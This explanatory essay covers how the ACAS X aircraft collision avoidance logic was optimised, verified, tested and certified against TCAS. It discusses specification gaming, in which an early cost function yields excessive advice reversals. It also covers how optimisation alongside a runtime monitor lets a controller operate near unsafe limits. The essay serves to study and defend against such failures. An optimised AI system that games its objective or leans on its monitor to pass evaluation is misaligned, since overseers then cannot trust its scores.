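Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer write in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that earlier researchers had optimised the advice from aircraft collision avoidance systems for a pilot who responds to every alert in the same predictable way. Safety can suffer if real pilots respond differently.

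*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) gives the example of a simplified model in which every pilot takes exactly five seconds to react. The optimal system stays silent during the last five seconds before a collision, because an alert carries a small penalty and, in the model, comes too late to help. But a real pilot might react at once and, with the standard climb (an acceleration of a quarter of gravity up to 1,500 feet per minute), gain about 86 feet in five seconds, which could be enough to avoid contact. In a simulation with the same five-second pilots, the silence would be scored as correct. The real system's model gives some probability to many different delays, much as domain randomisation varies the physics of a simulated robot.

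A controller that exploits a flaw found only in the simulator will fail in its first real trials. One that relies on an assumption that holds most of the time is more dangerous, because it will pass ordinary trials and fail when the assumption doesn't hold, perhaps years later.

### The case for optimised controllers

Hand-written controllers also contain wrong assumptions. TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is mandatory on large passenger aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers wrote its logic as a large set of rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots follow its instructions.

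TCAS assumes that pilots obey it. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, it told one pilot to climb and the other to descend. The first pilot instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that TCAS would have prevented the collision if it had detected that the first pilot had disobeyed and reversed its advice to the other.

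The rules are also hard to repair, because changing one can affect the risk of collision in ways that are difficult to predict. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that TCAS version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it changed little. More than 80% of the TCAS alerts recorded in the United States came during normal operations, and pilots who hear many needless alerts may stop trusting them.

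An optimiser can also find good ideas that experts have missed. In the simplified model, when two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, it is sometimes best to delay the alert until it becomes clearer which will end up higher, to avoid committing the pilot to the wrong direction. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

A fair comparison therefore sets the optimised controller against the best hand-designed alternative. The successor to TCAS, ACAS X, makes this comparison possible.

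### How ACAS X derives its logic

ACAS X is not an evolved controller. Its designers used dynamic programming, a method that calculates the best action in every situation its model contains. It cannot get stuck at a local optimum as an evolutionary search can. It is just as exposed to a bad cost function or a wrong model, though, which makes it a useful test of the evaluator's part in the problem. For the version that gives climb and descend advice, the method works as follows:

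1. Describe a situation by five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are dangerously close horizontally. Divide each continuous quantity into steps, so that the number of situations is finite.
2. For every situation and every possible piece of advice, estimate the probability of each situation that could follow. The estimate includes random accelerations by the other aircraft and random delays by the pilot.
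3. Assign costs. A near mid-air collision costs a great deal, while alerting the pilot, strengthening the advice and reversing it cost much less.
4. Start at the moment of possible collision and work backwards in time.

The expected cost of giving advice $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $c$ is the immediate cost and $P$ the probability that situation $s'$ follows. Working backwards means that the costs on the right are already known at each step. In 2012 the calculation took about ten minutes on one processor thread and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

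In flight, the system consults the table once a second. Its sensors are imperfect, so it works out a set of situations the aircraft might be in, averages the cost of each piece of advice across them according to how likely each situation is, and gives the advice with the lowest average.

An invented example shows how the costs shape the behaviour. Let a near mid-air collision cost 10,000 points and an alert 10, and suppose that an alert cuts the risk to a tenth. If the risk is $p$, silence costs $10{,}000p$ on average and an alert costs $10 + 1{,}000p$. The alert is cheaper when

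$$p > \frac{10}{9{,}000} \approx 0.11\%$$

If the designers double the penalty for an alert, the threshold doubles to 0.22%. Pilots then hear fewer needless alerts, but the risk must be higher before the system alerts them. The right threshold depends on how much risk people will accept for fewer alerts, so no calculation can determine it.

### Nine versions of the cost function

Holland and colleagues describe how the team revised the costs, recalculated the table and tested the result nine times over fifteen months. All nine versions had a substantially lower simulated collision risk than TCAS, but the first behaved in ways that pilots would not have accepted.

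| Measure | First version against TCAS | Ninth version against TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals of advice | nearly five times as many | 68% fewer |
| Advice to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | more | 28% fewer |

In one simulated encounter, the first version reversed its advice to the pilot ten times in 21 seconds and still did not resolve the conflict. Presumably the penalty for each reversal was small enough that a slight shift in the estimated positions could justify another. The team increased the penalty for the first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. They also added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one, which discouraged needlessly drastic manoeuvres.

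This episode counts as gaming if the best evidence of gaming is the designer's response, because the team watched the behaviour and then rewrote the cost function. It was a mild case, since the original function already penalised reversals and the fault was the size of the penalty rather than a loophole. Someone who checked only the collision risk would have approved the first version.

The usual measure of safety is the risk ratio, the number of near mid-air collisions with the system divided by the number without it. It was 1.48% for the ninth version of ACAS X and 3.60% for TCAS. For every 1,000 near mid-air collisions without either system, about 15 would happen with ACAS X and 36 with TCAS. ACAS X's own advice would cause about 8 of the 15. ACAS X also issued 50% or 59% fewer alerts than TCAS (the paper gives both figures).

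The reduction in alerts may be smaller in practice, because the comparison mainly replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had alerted a pilot. It would miss any alerts that ACAS X gives where TCAS did not. The safety advantage also varies by version. The ninth version of ACAS X reduced simulated collision risk by 59% compared with TCAS, while Kochenderfer and colleagues reported a 47% reduction for an earlier version in 2012.

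An omission from the model can matter as much as a wrong cost. In the same 2012 tests, the earlier version issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, an increase of over a third. The designers had not modelled these approaches explicitly because they carry little risk unless someone makes a mistake. A separate table for parallel runways later addressed the problem.

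### Checking 649 billion situations

Simulation tests a sample of encounters, while formal verification tries to prove that a system is safe in every situation that meets stated assumptions. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) took the second approach, in collaboration with the system's developers.

They began by calculating the situations in which each piece of advice is safe. Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives the advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot responds immediately with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, about 8 ft/s². After $t$ seconds, once it has reached the full climbing speed, the aircraft has gained

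$$25t - \frac{25^2}{2 \times 8.05} \approx 25t - 39 \ \text{feet}$$

An aircraft following the advice needs about 5.6 seconds to get 100 feet above another aircraft at the same altitude. If the two are closing at 1,000 feet per second, the advice is safe only when they are more than about 6,050 feet apart, which includes the required 500 feet of horizontal separation. The team derived such conditions for every combination of speeds and used a computer program to check the proof that following the advice under those conditions avoids a near mid-air collision.

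They then compared the conditions with the advice in the ACAS X table at 648,591,384,375 points. When the pilot was assumed to respond after three seconds, the advice at 2.3% of the points was not provably safe, although other advice would have been. The remaining 97.7% includes points where no advice could guarantee safety, so it does not measure how much of the table is safe.

In one of the failures, an aircraft was climbing while another descended towards it from 1,200 feet above. Left alone, they would have passed through the same altitude after 12 seconds, more than 1,800 feet apart horizontally. ACAS X told the climbing pilot to stop climbing. The descending aircraft reached the same altitude about 20 seconds later, just as the horizontal gap closed. Jeannin and colleagues traced the error mainly to the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers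 began improving it.

Failing the check does not necessarily mean a future collision, because the proof assumes that the pilot follows the advice forever, while ACAS X can correct itself a second later. A follow-up paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), extended the method to later changes of advice.

Passing such a check does not guarantee safety in flight. The 2015 proof assumes that sensors are perfect, the intruder flies in a straight line, and neither aircraft turns. The comparison covered only the points stored in the table, but in flight ACAS X blends the values of neighbouring points, which can produce advice that is not the best at any of them.

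### Proofs about a neural network

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. Its table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified aircraft equipment might not have enough memory for it. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes.

The imitation created a new problem, because a network can give bad advice on inputs that fall between the tested ones. *Reluplex* (2017) describes a method for proving statements about all the inputs in a given range. Each network had 300 units that either output zero or pass their input on unchanged. Fixing which units output zero reduces the network to a set of linear equations that a program can solve. Trying all $2^{300}$ combinations is impossible, so the method considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to.

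The method proved that none of the 42 networks it checked would ever advise "clear of conflict" (no action needed) when an intruder was directly ahead. For another property, it found an input on which a network disagreed with the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. A third property was false for 35 of 36 networks, and people then decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the property too strict. The list of properties is also a specification, and can be wrong in the same ways as a cost function.

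Some checks ran out of time. Even completed proofs were not fully guaranteed, because of rounding errors in the program's ordinary computer arithmetic.

A larger gap between these properties and safety is that each property concerns a single decision, while an aircraft avoids a collision through a sequence of them. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed whole flights in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They started from every kind of near mid-air collision, calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until no positions were left or the path led back to a normal starting distance.

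To limit the number of cases, the researchers rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, and calculated the networks' inputs from the rounded values. When the rounded system was unsafe, they used finer rounding until they found collisions that also occurred without rounding. The networks caused or failed to prevent some collisions even with perfect sensors, immediate compliance with their advice and an intruder that flew straight. This shows that a controller can pass proofs about its individual decisions and still fail at its purpose. The networks were an early prototype, so the result does not show that the current ACAS Xu is unsafe.

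### How many hours without a failure?

Where proof is unavailable, the evidence has to come from trials. Suppose a controller fails with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If a controller's failure rate $p$ is larger than $3/n$, the chance that it completes $n$ independent trials without a failure is less than $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. After $n$ trials without a failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. For 100 trials, this upper limit is about 3%.

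Safety engineers may want a rate as low as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of operation without a failure. According to Katz and colleagues, the world's jet transports now fly a little over 75 million hours a year, so the whole fleet would need about 40 years to fly that many hours.

Even aviation's record does not support such a claim. Before a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, jet transports had gone nine years without a mid-air collision. At today's level of traffic, that is about 675 million flight hours. The formula then supports a rate of at most one collision per 225 million hours, but this is too favourable because the period was chosen for having no collisions.

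Simulation can supply the hours. The computing centre MGHPCC reports billions of hours of simulated flight for ACAS X. But these hours only put a bound on the failure rate in the simulator. Suppose one real hour in a million contains a situation the simulator does not model, and the controller fails in 1% of those hours. This alone gives one failure in 100 million hours, ten times the target rate, no matter how many simulated hours pass without a failure.

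Showing that one controller is better than another takes much less simulation than establishing an absolute failure rate. If the older system has a near mid-air collision in one of every 4,600 simulated encounters, a few million encounters produce hundreds of failures to compare. This is one reason a risk ratio is practical where an absolute rate is not, although both depend on how realistic the encounters are.

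### Why the optimiser's own trials do not count

The $3/n$ bound assumes that someone chose the controller before seeing the trials. Suppose instead that a search tests 10,000 controllers in 300 random trials each, and that every one of them really fails 2% of the time. The chance that a given controller gets through without a failure is

$$0.98^{300} \approx 0.23\%$$

so about 23 of the 10,000 have a perfect record. The search returns one of these, and the formula then puts its failure rate below 1%, half the true value. In 300 new trials the controller would almost certainly fail at least once.

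Correcting for 10,000 candidates replaces the 3 in the formula with $\ln(10{,}000/0.05)$, or about 12.2, which raises the limit to 4.1%. This works if each candidate is tested on fresh random trials. If the search reuses the same trials and bases later candidates on the results, the correction has to cover every controller the search could have produced. That makes the correction useless for a large neural network, so the practical solution is to reserve some trials that the search never uses.

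Tests that guide the tuning of a controller stop being independent evidence, even when people tune it by hand. The ACAS X team looked at test results before each revision, so its later results were not independent. Luck probably contributed little to those results, because there were only nine versions and millions of simulated encounters. But new encounters generated by the same model would have repeated any error in that model.

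### What the safeguards miss

A held-out evaluator, which the search never uses, catches exploits that depend on flaws in the one the search does use. ACAS X had a partial held-out evaluator. Dynamic programming used a simple model of aircraft motion, while the tests used both encounters based on nine months of radar recordings and replays of real encounters in which TCAS had alerted a pilot. The replays exposed the first version's excessive reversals. But the tests assumed a standard pilot response, so they would have been poor at revealing whether the controller depended on that assumption. A held-out evaluator also loses its independence as designers keep revising the controller in response to its results.

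Hard constraints forbid an action whatever its score. They help when designers know that an action is always wrong, such as advising an aircraft to descend when it is already very low. Otherwise they can rule out an action that is needed. ACAS X puts an infinite penalty on a second reversal, which stops it from confusing pilots but also rules out a second reversal when that might be the only way to avoid a collision. At Überlingen, the older system's rules blocked a reversal that would have saved the aircraft.

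Runtime assurance leaves the complex controller in place and adds a simple monitor. Jeannin and colleagues discussed a version of this with the ACAS X developers:

1. The table proposes some advice.
2. A monitor checks whether the advice is provably safe in the current situation.
3. If it is, the pilot receives it.
4. If not, the monitor replaces it with advice that is safe, when such advice exists.

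The main advantage is that nobody has to understand the whole table. The proof has to cover only the monitor and its alternatives, which are much simpler. If the proof's assumptions hold and the monitor acts in time, an exploit in the table cannot cause a collision.

To act in time, though, the monitor has to intervene while the aircraft are still far apart. In the example of two aircraft closing at 1,000 feet per second, this distance is about 6,050 feet, or 9,050 feet if the monitor must allow for a pilot who stays level for three seconds before responding. Allowing for turns and sensor errors increases it further. A cautious monitor would therefore interrupt many encounters that would have ended safely, and needless alerts were among the main reasons for replacing TCAS. The monitor also uses the same sensors as the controller, so a false position can cause errors in both.

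If the monitor runs during optimisation, it prevents the failures that would have lowered the score, so the controller incurs little penalty for operating near the limit. The designers can avoid this by lowering the score for each intervention, or by testing the controller with the monitor switched off.

The alternative is to build the proof into the optimisation by giving unsafe advice a prohibitive penalty. This needs no extra component on the aircraft, but someone has to decide how large the penalty should be. Jeannin and colleagues also suggested adding the penalty during flight, using the mechanism ACAS X already uses to adjust its penalties near the ground.

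### Release in stages

Flight tests begin with a few planned encounters. For ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS on airliners, the team flew 279 encounters in two series. The results helped correct both the simulation tools and the system. Even with no failures, 279 encounters could only have shown that the failure rate was below about 1% for encounters of that kind. Katz and colleagues note that such tests are not meant to prove that a system meets its safety requirements.

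Next, the team flew ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months in ordinary traffic. The flights showed that the warnings about nearby aircraft and the tracking software both needed adjustment. Nobody had scripted these encounters, so the trial could expose assumptions that the designers had also built into their simulators. However, it could provide little evidence about events that happen once in millions of hours.

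Monitoring continues after release. Every time TCAS or ACAS X advises a manoeuvre, it broadcasts a report, which regulators and researchers collect to look for problems. These reports are good evidence of needless or confusing advice. But if the system should have advised a manoeuvre and did not, there is no such report, and finding the failure takes separate radar data or a pilot's account. Monitoring also detects failures only after they happen, which is acceptable for a needless alert but not for a collision.

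### What the approval process checks

Aviation regulators have already approved a computer-optimised controller. According to Lee and colleagues, RTCA, the American body that writes standards for aircraft electronics, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. Katz and colleagues report that the designers regularly present safety and alert figures to committees of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and air traffic controllers, and that other groups often evaluate the system independently. Once the committees agree, RTCA and its European counterpart publish a standard that includes the logic as computer code. Aviation authorities then tell manufacturers how to build equipment that meets the standard, and approve its installation on each type of aircraft.

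A manufacturer has to show that its equipment follows the published logic. Equipment that follows the logic perfectly will pass even if the logic came from a bad cost function. The designers and committees would have to catch a gamed objective earlier, when they decide whether the costs express what pilots and passengers need.

None of the steps that Katz and colleagues describe is explicitly aimed at gaming of the design objective, but several reduce the risk of it. The committees look at reversals, crossings and needless alerts as well as collision risk, so they are likely to notice a controller that does well on one measure at the expense of the others. Pilots, who did not supply the cost function, take part in the decision. The process also benefits from a narrow task, decades of recorded encounters and an earlier system to compare with, advantages that the makers of a new kind of robot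 will usually lack.

Katz and colleagues expect that certifying neural networks will require new processes that consider the wider system in which a network operates. A rule aimed at specification gaming could draw on the ACAS X record and require developers to report every change they made to the objective, along with the behaviour that prompted it. It could also require the controller to pass a final test on an evaluator that neither the developers nor the search had used before.
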